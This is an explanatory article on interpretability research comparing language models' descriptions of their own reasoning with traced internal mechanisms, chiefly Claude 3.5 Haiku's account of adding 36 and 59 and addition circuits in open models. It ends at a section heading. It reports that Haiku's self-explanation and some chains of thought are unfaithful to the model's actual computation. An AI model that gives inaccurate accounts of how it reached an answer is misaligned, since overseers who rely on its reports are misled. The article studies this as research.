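# What language models say about their own computation, compared with what is found inside them

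## Answering and explaining as two computations

Large language models will usually give an account of how they reached an answer, and researchers can sometimes check that account against the computation inside the model. The two do not always agree. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its answer to 36 + 59 by the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, but *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced two parallel calculations, one roughly estimating the sum and the other finding its last digit.

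A *self-description* is what a model writes about how it produced an answer. The term excludes what a model writes about its character or feelings. Understanding how a self-description can be wrong, and how anyone could find out, requires a rough picture of how a model produces text.

### How a model produces an answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. A model might do the same, or it might have memorised a similar sentence and skipped Texas.

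The model first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Models differ in how they split text, sometimes in odd ways. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Each token becomes a long list of numbers, called a vector, which then goes through a stack of *layers*. The numbers at a given layer and token position are the *activations* there.

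A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other token positions, though only from earlier ones. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector that came in; each adds something to it:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The vector that builds up in this way at each position is the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, stress that the residual stream at any depth therefore equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far, so researchers can ask what a single component contributed.

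In the Dallas sentence, the model makes its prediction at the last token, "is". The starting vector for "is" contains no information about Dallas or capitals, so attention has to bring in both from earlier in the sentence. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks one. This run from input to prediction is called a *forward pass*, and it yields one token. To get another, the program appends the new token to the text and runs the model again.

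Only the chosen token appears as text. If the model works out "Texas" before it outputs "Austin", the user doesn't see "Texas", which exists as a pattern of activations.

### The explanation comes later

Suppose the user now types "How did you get that?" and the model replies that Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. The model generates this reply in new forward passes, one for each token, and their input includes the original question, the word "Austin" and the user's follow-up. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, a paper on standards of evidence for self-explanation, points out that nothing guarantees that these later passes use the representation that drove the answer. They could produce a plausible explanation from the answer alone. This would be easy in the Dallas case, because anyone who knows some American geography and sees "Dallas", "capital" and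 "Austin" together can supply "Texas". The reply would read the same even if the model had memorised the sentence.

The explaining passes may, however, have more than words to go on. While a model generates text, the program keeps a store of keys and values, which attention uses to reach earlier positions. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this store as the model's memory from one token to the next. Whatever the layers computed about Texas at the word "is" may therefore still be available when the model writes its explanation. Experiments are needed to show whether the explanation draws on it.

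A correct explanation does not show that the model had access to its own computation, because a good guess would also be correct. For this reason, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes from its definition of introspection any description that could be inferred from the model's earlier outputs. A model may also accurately describe itself as a transformer-based language model simply because it learned the phrase in training.

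The example so far has been a *post-hoc explanation*, a self-description that follows the answer. The answer and explanation can come in the same reply. One prompt in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) asks for an answer and then one to three sentences of explanation. Because the model writes from left to right, it has already written the answer when it begins the explanation.

A *chain of thought* consists of reasoning steps that the model writes before its answer, and here the text can do some of the work. If the model first writes "Dallas is in Texas", the pass that produces "Austin" has the word "Texas" in its input and only needs the capital. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on explainable AI for mobile networks, gives the arrangement in symbols. With *x* for the question, *t* for the written steps and *y* for the answer,

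p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) · p(y | x, t)

which means that the model first samples the steps and then samples an answer given the question and the steps. For a post-hoc explanation *e* the order is the other way round:

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y)

The answer's term does not contain *e*, so the explanation cannot have influenced the answer. In the chain-of-thought formula, the answer's term does contain *t*, so the chain of thought can influence the answer, but it may not. The model may have arrived at "Austin" before it wrote anything about Texas, in which case the steps did not affect the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) examines such cases. Researchers call an explanation or a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, so a chain of thought can be unfaithful even though it comes before the answer.

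### Tools for looking inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer what a network computes. Lincroft and colleagues divide its techniques into observational and interventional ones. Observational techniques read the activations without changing them, which can show what the model represents. Showing what the model uses requires an interventional technique, which changes an activation and measures the effect on the output.

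Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for *features*, patterns in the activations that stand for something a person can name. They often find these by training a second network to rebuild the model's activations from a large stock of patterns, with only a few active at a time. Someone then reads the texts that activate a pattern most strongly and gives the pattern a label. If a "Texas" feature is active on the Dallas sentence, that is a reason to think the model represents Texas there. But the label is a person's rough interpretation. For example, one of the Texas features that Lindsey and colleagues found on this sentence responds to text about law and government in Texas, which has little to do with the feature's role here.

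An *attribution graph* is a tentative account of how features produce one prediction. Lindsey and colleagues replace the model's MLPs with a more readable substitute containing 30 million features, and calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output. They then remove the weak links and group features with similar meanings. For the Dallas sentence, the graph runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" together with "capital" to "Austin". It also contains direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin".

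Such a graph describes the substitute, so it is a hypothesis about the real model. It includes "error nodes" for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce, which nobody can interpret. It covers a single prompt, and it cannot explain why the model attended to one word rather than another, because it takes the original model's attention patterns as given. Lindsey and colleagues also estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes.

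Researchers test such a hypothesis by intervening on the original model. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average value. Lindsey and colleagues used a stronger variant, setting features to a negative multiple of their original value. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, activity in the "Texas" features fell and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Both effects matched the predictions from the graph.

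Ablation can destroy more than the information being tested, though. The activations in the Dallas sentence also encode that the text is English and that it states a fact, and losing either could ruin the answer without revealing anything about Texas. An ablation that changes nothing can also mislead. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup components, which stay idle until a researcher disables the part that normally does the job and then partly take over. In one earlier measurement, the backups made up about 70 percent of the lost contribution, so the disabled part looked much less important than it was.

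*Activation patching* is more selective. The researcher runs the model on one sentence, saves some activations, and writes them into a run on a second sentence that differs in one respect. If the only difference is "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", nearly everything else stays constant, including the language and the request for a capital. If activations from the Oakland run then make the Dallas sentence end in "Sacramento", those activations carry what distinguishes the two sentences. Lindsey and colleagues did a version of this with features. They suppressed "Texas", switched on the "California" features from the Oakland sentence, and got "Sacramento". This is much better evidence for an intermediate Texas step than the graph alone.

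The direction of a patch determines what it can show. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish activations that are *sufficient* to restore a behaviour from those that are *necessary* to maintain it. If a second sentence is about the governor of the state containing Oakland, writing "Texas" into that run should produce the governor of Texas. An experimenter hoping for "Austin" might conclude that the Texas activations do nothing, but "Austin" needs both Texas and the request for a capital, and the patch supplied only Texas. Writing "California" into the Dallas run would remove "Austin". If two routes could each produce the answer alone, the tests would mislead in the opposite way, because removing either route would leave the answer unchanged.

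Almost any foreign activation may shift the output somewhat. Eftekharizadeh therefore asks for a control that resembles the intervention as closely as possible but lacks the identity of the thing under test, and counts only the effect beyond that of the control. For the Dallas sentence, a shift away from "Austin" would be weak evidence on its own, because inserting California should change the answer to "Sacramento".

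The last tool is the *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from activations. For example, researchers could collect the activations for hundreds of city names and train a probe to identify the state each city is in. If the probe succeeds on cities that were not in its training data, the activations contain information about the state, or something closely correlated with it. This result does not show that the model uses that information.

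Suppose the prompt were "The first letter of the word Dallas is". The probe might well decode "Texas" from the activations at "Dallas", since the model could represent the state whenever the name appears, but Texas plays no part in producing "D". Controlled tests in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) support this, showing that a probe could extract a property with high accuracy even when the task did not need it. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

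A probe's success can also be misleading, for instance when the probe is powerful enough to learn arbitrary patterns. Researchers guard against this by training the same kind of probe on random labels and checking how much worse it does. A probe can also miss information that is present, because it may be too simple for the way the model stores that information. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to erase or swap what the probe found and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same after an erasure, the model may still have used the information, since it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

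### What a comparison needs

Checking a self-description against a mechanism requires a description specific enough to be false. "I used my knowledge of American geography" fits any mechanism researchers could find for the Dallas sentence. But "I worked out that the state was Texas and then recalled its capital" implies that something in the model represents Texas before the answer appears, and that replacing that representation with one of another state should change the answer to that state's capital.

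The comparison also needs evidence about the mechanism that is independent of what the model says. Questioning the model further only produces more self-description, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* starts from the problem that conversation alone cannot distinguish genuine introspection from *confabulation*, a sincere-sounding but ungrounded account given without intent to deceive or awareness that it is made up. The evidence should come from the same model and, as far as possible, the same prompt. Researchers should also avoid adjusting their interpretation to fit the result; Lindsey and colleagues chose their feature labels and groupings before they measured the effects of their interventions. Failing to find a step that the model describes is weak evidence that the description is false. When one test for a causal route fails, Eftekharizadeh allows only the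 verdict "not established", since the influence may run through a part of the model that nobody tested. The evidence against a description is stronger when researchers find a different mechanism and can change the answer by changing that mechanism.

Finally, researchers have to decide what counts as a match. The Dallas graph contains both the two-step route and the shortcut, but the model's imagined explanation mentions only the two steps. That explanation passes if the rule is that the described steps must exist and affect the answer, but it may fail if the rule is that it must leave out nothing important. Researchers have to choose the rule before making the comparison, because almost any description will match if it is general enough. For example, every route to "Austin" begins with the prompt and ends with the name of a city.

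## How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and how it said it did

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes and rejects two ways a language model might add 36 and 59. The model could have memorised the answer, since there are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Or it could follow the schoolbook method in one forward pass. A pupil using that method adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The pupil has to add the ones column first to know whether there is a 1 to carry. Because the method has definite steps in a fixed order, researchers can look for it inside a model.

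The evidence comes from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the methods companion to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Both papers use the prompt "calc: 36+59=". The team included the prefix because they also studied an 18-layer research model, which adds much better with it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small production model, doesn't need the prefix. Its top prediction was correct on all of the team's addition prompts, compared with 98.6 percent for the research model.

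### Reading a feature from 10,000 sums

Researchers risk mislabelling a feature that responds to numbers if they rely on the texts that activate it. One of Haiku's features is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought it meant "the sum ends in 5", because a number ending in 5 tended to come next in the texts they read.

For numbers from 0 to 99, however, they could check every sum. They ran all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" and recorded how active each feature was at the equals sign. An *operand plot* shows the results for one feature as a square, with a along one side, b along the other, and a mark wherever the feature is active.

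The pattern of marks shows what the feature responds to. A feature for "the sum is near 92" produces a single diagonal band, because pairs with about the same sum lie along a diagonal. A feature for "the sum ends in 5" produces thin parallel diagonals for sums of 5, 15, 25 and so on. A feature that responds only to the rough size of one of the numbers produces a band parallel to a side of the square. The feature for 6 and 9 produces a grid of dots at pairs such as 36+59 and 46+19. It has no mark at 32+43, although that sum also ends in 5, so the plot distinguishes it from the feature for sums ending in 5, which the team had confused with it when they had only text to work from.

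An operand plot completely describes a feature's activity on these 10,000 sums. The feature may also be active on quite different text, which the plot doesn't cover.

### Two routes to 95

Haiku predicts the answer at the equals sign, so information about both numbers has to get there first. Features at the numbers themselves pick out the last digit, the approximate size and the exact value. Attention brings this information to the equals sign, where other features represent facts such as "add something near 57" and "add something ending in 9". From here the graph divides into pathways that run side by side:

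rough size: something near 36 + something near 60 → the sum is near 92

last digit: something ending in 6 + something ending in 9 → the sum ends in 5

The numbers in the first line don't add up, because each one is a person's approximate label for a range of values. For example, a feature labelled "near 57" can be active for 59.

Lindsey and colleagues call the features in the middle of each line *lookup table* features because they connect a combination of inputs to a property of the sum. In the last-digit pathway, the table contains the sums of one-digit numbers, which many people know by heart. So Haiku has memorised something, but far less than a table of all 10,000 answers.

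The pathways meet near the end of the network, and each raises the scores of many possible answers. The estimate favours numbers around 92, and the last-digit pathway favours 5, 15, 25 and so on, so 95 gets strong support from both. Because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, the estimate only has to put the sum closer to 95 than to 85 or 105. The model gets the 9 in the tens place without any step that adds a carried 1 to 3 and 5, and neither paper describes a group of features that represents a carry.

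Ameisen and colleagues also show a third pathway, of moderate precision, between the one that roughly estimates the sum and the one that computes its last digit. Shorter accounts leave it out. Even with this pathway included, almost none of the features represent the complete answer until the model's last layers.

It may seem odd that the model needs lookup features at all, when it could go straight from the two numbers to their sum. Ameisen and colleagues show that one step can't do this. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. If it takes those inputs directly from the two numbers, its total has the form

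total(a, b) = f(a) + g(b) + constant

and it follows that

total(1, 4) + total(2, 3) = total(1, 3) + total(2, 4)

because both sides contain f(1), f(2), g(3) and g(4). A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for 1+4 and for 2+3, so both totals on the left would have to be high. But then at least one of the totals on the right would be high as well, and the feature would be wrongly active for 1+3 or 2+4. The model therefore needs an intermediate step that responds to narrower combinations. The features for a sum ending in 5 receive input from the lookup feature for 6 and 9, from another for 7 and 8, and from others of the same kind.

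### Interfering with the sum

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time in Haiku itself and measured the effect on later groups and on the answer.

When the researchers suppressed the last-digit features of either number, the whole last-digit pathway became inactive, including the lookup feature for 6 and 9 and the features for a sum ending in 5. The features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact. When they suppressed the features for rough size, the estimate disappeared but the last-digit pathway stayed active. This is the best evidence in either paper that the two pathways work separately. It is also evidence against Haiku carrying the 1, because in the schoolbook method the tens digit depends on the ones column, and Haiku's answer stayed in the nineties when the ones column was disrupted. It answered 91 without the "ends in 9" features and confidently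 answered 98 without the "ends in 6" features.

The last digits of those wrong answers are harder to explain. An answer of 98 looks as if the model had added 9 to itself, but then the other test should have made it add 6 to itself and answer 92. It answered 91, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into these numbers. When they instead suppressed the lookup features for 6 and 9, Haiku's predictions spread over a range of about five numbers, roughly as expected if the model still had an estimate of the sum but had lost the last digit.

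The most specific test used a text with no visible sum. Lindsey and colleagues had looked for other places where the lookup feature for 6 and 9 was active. One was a table of astronomical measurements in which a period began at minute 6 and the earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted an end at minute 45. Others were academic citations. In one of these, the model has to predict the publication year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. The graph for this prediction contains five of the features from the plain arithmetic prompts, as well as features for journals founded around 1960 and journals founded in a year ending in 0.

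On this prompt, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9. Since 9 + 9 = 18, the year should then end in 8, and the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Suppressing the original feature also changed the prediction, mostly through the sum features it feeds and only weakly through its direct effect on the output, as the graph implied. As with Texas and California, the swap is better evidence than the suppression, because the researchers could predict which digit it should produce.

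The swap doesn't rule out the schoolbook method, though, because both 6+9 and 9+9 carry a 1. A model that used that method with a memorised table of digits would also have gone from 1995 to 1998. Swapping in a pair without a carry, such as 1 and 2, would distinguish the two methods. The schoolbook method would give 1983, because the tens column would lose its extra 1, while a separate estimate would keep the answer close to 1995 and give 1993. Lindsey and colleagues describe no swap of this kind, so the evidence against a carry comes mainly from the suppression experiments.

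Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, makes a similar complaint about research on arithmetic in language models generally. Most of the studies that Dalton reviews avoid sums with carries, and none found a representation that researchers could alter to change a digit and also update the carry correctly. Dalton considers the results of Lindsey and colleagues suggestive but not definitive evidence on whether large models use conventional algorithms.

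### What Haiku replied

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Haiku could describe any of this computation. They first wrote, "Answer in one word. What is 36+59?" and Haiku answered "95". They then asked, "Briefly, how did you get that?" Haiku replied that it had added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, and then added the tens (3+5+1=9).

The reply describes only the schoolbook method, adding the ones first and then carrying to the tens. The graph shows two calculations running in parallel, one of which is an estimate that the reply doesn't mention. The sum of 6 and 9 does have a counterpart in the graph, so one could argue that the reply is partly true.

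The graph and the reply came from different prompts, so Haiku might have added one way after a bare "calc:" and another way when a user asked in words. To check, Lindsey and colleagues computed a second graph for the conversation, working backwards from the answer 95, and found the same input, add, lookup table and sum features. They report this in a single sentence and describe no interventions on the longer prompt. The causal evidence therefore still comes from the short prompt and the citation, but the same features probably do the same thing in the conversation.

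The second graph shows how Haiku reached the answer. The researchers published no graph for the explanation, so this case doesn't show what Haiku computed as it wrote that it had carried the 1.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model lacks "metacognitive" insight into its ability to add, and they attribute the mismatch to models learning to add and to explain in different ways. Anthropic writes, slightly more cautiously, that Claude "seems to be unaware" of its strategies. Both statements go further than the exchange, which shows that on this occasion Haiku described a method other than the one researchers traced. Haiku might have had usable information about its method and still given the explanation that a teacher would expect. A more specific question, such as whether it had estimated the total first, might have revealed more, but the paper reports only one wording of the question.

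### What the graph leaves out

All of this assumes that the graph accurately describes how Haiku does the addition. The substitute network behind the graph gives exactly the same output as Haiku on any one prompt, but only because the researchers add the error nodes back in, so the identical output is not evidence that the two networks work the same way.

They have to add back a considerable amount. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 percent for the largest substitute they built for Haiku, with an average of 235 features active on each token. This error is averaged across layers, so it doesn't show how much of the computation for 36+59 is hidden in error nodes. Some of that computation could be there, including a carry.

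The researchers lose more information when they make the graph readable. Their standard pruning cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about ten and reduces the share of behaviour that the graph explains by about 20 percent. For the final diagrams, they also drop necessary but uninteresting features, such as those that register that the prompt is about maths, and they deliberately didn't measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain. The graphs also show only active features by default, so if Haiku's answer depended on something that kept a feature inactive, a reader wouldn't see it.

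Because the graph takes Haiku's attention patterns as given, it is much less useful for some prompts than for others. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. Haiku correctly answers "B", and the graph traces this to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", but it doesn't show how Haiku determined that 1945 was the correct option. The researchers report many prompts for which this limitation made their graphs essentially useless. It matters less for the addition prompt, because the interesting part of the calculation happens after the two numbers have reached the equals sign. The graph still can't show how Haiku selects those numbers, which matters more in a conversation than in "calc: 36+59=".

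Interventions avoid some of these difficulties because they act on the real model, but not every successful intervention is informative. The researchers hold attention fixed during the experiments too, so if the graph links one feature directly to another, suppressing the first will almost automatically weaken the second. Effects further along the chain are more informative, especially effects on the answer. The answers 98, 91 and 1998 therefore deserve more weight than the observation that suppressing a digit feature weakened the lookup feature next to it.

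The interventions are also coarse. Ameisen and colleagues typically changed several features at once, tried different ranges of layers, and used the range that gave the largest effect. They attempted a finer check on the 18-layer model by making the same change to the model and its substitute and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects in the two networks had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. It is unknown how Haiku would score on the same check.

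Despite these weaknesses, the interventions are good evidence that the estimate and the last-digit lookup exist and affect the answer. It is much harder to show that the model computes no carry anywhere, because a carry could make a small third contribution that the features fail to capture.

### One exchange about one sum

There is more evidence about how Haiku adds than about how it explains its addition. Ameisen and colleagues also examined the connections among the features active across the 10,000 sums. They found a more general version of the same arrangement, in which features for the individual numbers feed lookup features, which feed features for the sum. Lindsey and colleagues found lookup features inside longer calculations too. When Haiku completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, features for 4+5 push towards an answer of 9 and also feed other features that use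 the 9 as an intermediate result.

The self-description, by contrast, is a single reply. The paper doesn't report how often Haiku gives the same explanation if the user asks again, rephrases the question or chooses other numbers. A sum such as 32+45 would make a particularly good test, because it involves no carrying and a correct account of the schoolbook method would have to leave that step out.

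Tracing a model's computation takes much more effort than asking the model about it. Anthropic estimated in March 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. People outside the company can't trace Claude because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's weights, but they can trace open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that produces attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. Neuronpedia, the site that hosts the interactive version of the tools, has published replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups.

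No one appears to have published a repeat of the whole comparison, both tracing a sum and asking the model how it did it, on a later Claude model or over a large number of sums. Dalton studied addition in an open model, Olmo-3-7B, but asked it either for the answer alone or for its reasoning before the answer, and did not ask afterwards how it had reached the answer.

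## What researchers have found inside other models that add

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation might have been true of a different network. If a network carries the 1 in 36 + 59, and researchers could remove only that 1, the network should answer 85 instead of 95. Several groups have traced how open models add, and some have looked directly for a carry, but they did not study how the models would explain their addition.

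### A bag of heuristics

A model could add by combining many small rules, each too imprecise to give the answer alone, without having any method that works for all numbers. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, call this a "bag of heuristics" and argue that four open models work this way: Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. All four treat each number, up to some limit, as one token, so they have to produce the whole answer in a single forward pass.

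Each rule belongs to a neuron, a single unit in an MLP that raises the scores of certain tokens when active. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to results that leave a particular remainder when divided by a given number, to digit patterns, or to two equal numbers. For 36 + 59, a neuron for sums in the nineties and another for sums ending in 5 would both raise the score of 95.

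Nikankin and colleagues looked for the parts of the model involved in arithmetic by replacing the output of one MLP or attention head at a time with its output on a different problem. They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where the middle and late MLPs produce the answer. When they replaced everything outside this circuit with average activations, the circuit retained 96 percent of the model's performance, measured by the correct answer's score relative to the highest score. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for each operator.

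The researchers matched 91 percent of these neurons to at least one rule, by a fairly loose standard. A neuron qualified if there was more than 60 percent overlap between the problems that most activated it and the problems the rule covered. When they disabled all the neurons for one rule at a time, accuracy on the problems that rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 percent, and it fell less on other problems. Nikankin and colleagues attribute the remaining accuracy partly to other rules that apply to the same problem, and a second experiment supports this explanation. For each problem, they disabled neurons from several of the rules that covered it, which reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number from rules that didn't. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 neurons per layer from the rules that covered a problem brought accuracy close to zero.

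The account explains the model's mistakes less well. The researchers expected the model to fail where too few rules applied, but the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, though these gave the correct answer slightly less support. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose the types of rule by looking for patterns that people recognise, so the neurons could be part of a larger arrangement that these categories don't capture.

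### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose such an arrangement. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B again, along with Llama 3.1 8B, on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In GPT-J's activations for different numbers, they found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. To these they added a pattern that repeats every 100 numbers and a component that grows in a straight line with the number. A circle combined with a line makes a *helix*, the shape of a spiral staircase, and they use the word for all these components together.

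On a circle with period T, the number a sits at the angle

angle = 360° × a / T

minus any full turns. With period 10, each step of 1 is 36 degrees. The number 36 therefore sits where 6 does, at 216 degrees, and 59 sits where 9 does, at 324 degrees. The two angles add up to 540 degrees, which is a full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. The full turn is the 10 that a pupil would carry, and the circle simply loses it.

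The other circles supply different information about the sum:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum, minus full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, if the sum is below 100 |

The circle with period 100 could give the whole answer if the model read it perfectly. But neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so an error of 10 degrees could turn 95 into 92. The same error on the circle with period 10 would still leave 5 as the nearest digit. A model that combines the two gets the approximate size from the long period and the last digit from the short one, much as Haiku does with its two pathways. The numbers 18 and 118 fall at the same point on all four circles, because every period divides 100 evenly, so only the straight-line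 component distinguishes them.

A network has no protractor, so it would have to store each angle as a cosine and a sine and combine them with an identity such as

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

For 36 + 59 with period 10, this gives (−0.81)(0.81) − (−0.59)(−0.59), or about −1, which is the cosine of 180 degrees. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the models do something like this, but could not isolate the step in any of them. They have good evidence for the helices of the two numbers and of the sum, but much less for the rotation that is supposed to connect them.

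Their main causal test measured how well the helix preserves the information GPT-J needs for addition. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in activations for the right one. Real activations raised the score of the right answer by up to 8.34. Activations reconstructed from the helix formula raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical compression of the same size and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal relevance, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything.

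In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. The sum's helix had less causal effect in Llama 3.1 8B, perhaps because its MLPs have a different design. The rotation account therefore fits worst in the most accurate of the three models. Llama got 98 percent of the sums right, compared with 80.5 percent for GPT-J and 77.2 percent for Pythia-6.9B.

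### A circuit for each digit

*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) proposes that separate groups of MLP neurons handle each column of digits in parallel. For 347 + 231, one group would handle 7 + 1, another 4 + 3, and a third 3 + 2. This sounds closer to the schoolbook method, though a pupil adds the columns in order.

Researchers looked for groups of neurons whose activity distinguishes between digit sums in one column. A neuron in the ones group should respond similarly to 157 + 431 and 767 + 211, because both have 7 + 1 in the ones column. They then replaced one group's activity on a problem with its activity on another problem. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773, so replacing only the ones group's activity on the first problem with its activity on the second should change the answer to 573.

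It often did. The table gives the share of additions in which the transplant changed the answer to exactly the predicted number:

| Model | Ones | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These results use the selection threshold that worked best in each case, so they somewhat overstate the effect. Even so, the probability of the predicted answer rose much more than the probability of answers with a different digit changed, which is hard to explain unless the groups are at least partly separate.

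The first experiments avoided carries. In a follow-up on Llama 3 8B, Baeumel and colleagues took the ones group from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, and put it into 347 + 231. If the ones group also sent a carry to the tens column, the answer should become 582. If it supplied only the digit, the answer should become 572. Across 200 such pairs, answers without the carry gained much more probability than answers with it. They infer that the model probably handles carries somewhere else. They did not find where, so the statement "I carried the 1" is neither confirmed nor refuted for this model.

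Google's Gemma 2 9B reads and writes one digit per token, so it needs only the 5 to begin the answer 578. The researchers found a different pattern in this model, with a large hundreds group, a smaller tens group that soon shrinks in the following layers, and no ones group. They suggest the tens group may check whether a carry will affect the hundreds digit, but they did not test this.

### Networks with a carry

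Researchers had already found carry circuits in small transformers trained only on addition. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), Quirke and Barez studied a one-layer network that added five-digit numbers. It processed the digits in parallel streams, with some parts adding pairs of digits and others detecting a carry from the column to the right. It had trouble when a carry had to pass through several columns that each summed to 9, as in 44445 + 55555. In 2024, Quirke, Neo and Barez studied larger networks that handled these carries and could also subtract. "I carried the 1" would be a reasonable description of what such a network does, but the network can't produce words to describe its own computation.

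Small models don't necessarily add by carrying, however. The rotation account began with one-layer transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, Zhong and colleagues then found another method, which they named "Pizza", in networks trained on the same task.

*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports a causal test for carries in a six-layer transformer with 4.8 million parameters that multiplies numbers. Each digit of the answer depends on a column sum plus an incoming carry. When the researchers replaced activations from examples with a carry of 5 with activations from individually matched examples with a carry of 10, the digit changed to the one implied by the new carry in 85 to 95 percent of cases. When they used the average activation of an unmatched group instead,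 the figure was about 10 percent, because the average mixed the carry with differences in the column sums. A poorly matched test could therefore miss a carry that the network uses.

This possibility makes failed searches in larger models hard to interpret. Dalton tried two such interventions on Olmo-3-7B. One targeted a set of directions that seemed to encode the carry, and the other copied short stretches of the residual stream between runs. Neither supported a simple causal account of carrying, but Dalton cautions that the model may still contain the carry information.

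The best candidate for a carry in a general-purpose model comes from Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*. They gave Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes one digit per token from left to right, so at each column it has to anticipate a carry from columns it has not yet written. Wen and colleagues propose that it estimates a continuous "carry potential":

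potential = (next column's sum) / 10 + (the following column's sum) / 100 + …

The carry is the potential rounded down. In the tens column of 36 + 59, the potential would be 15/10 = 1.5, which gives a carry of 1.

If the model's estimate is slightly noisy, the model should make most of its carry errors when the potential is close to a whole number. The observed errors followed this pattern, and the fitted noise had a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that much noise, a potential of 0.95 would produce a false carry about 16 percent of the time, while a potential of 1.5 would almost never produce a wrong carry. A probe recovered the correct incoming carry from the last layer with 96.84 percent accuracy.

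The causal evidence is weaker. The researchers moved last-layer activations along the line from a typical "4 with a carry of 1" to a typical "5 with a carry of 2", and the model's preference switched from 4 to 5. But those two states also differ in the digit the model is about to write, so the intervention may have changed the digit directly, not the carry. Wen and colleagues acknowledge they have not located the full circuit. If they are right, Qwen3-4B does use a carry, but computes it by estimating the size of everything to the right, which is not how a pupil would do it.

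*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) used probes to follow addition through the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but it states that its results do not prove that the model follows a carry procedure.

### Different wordings and different levels of skill

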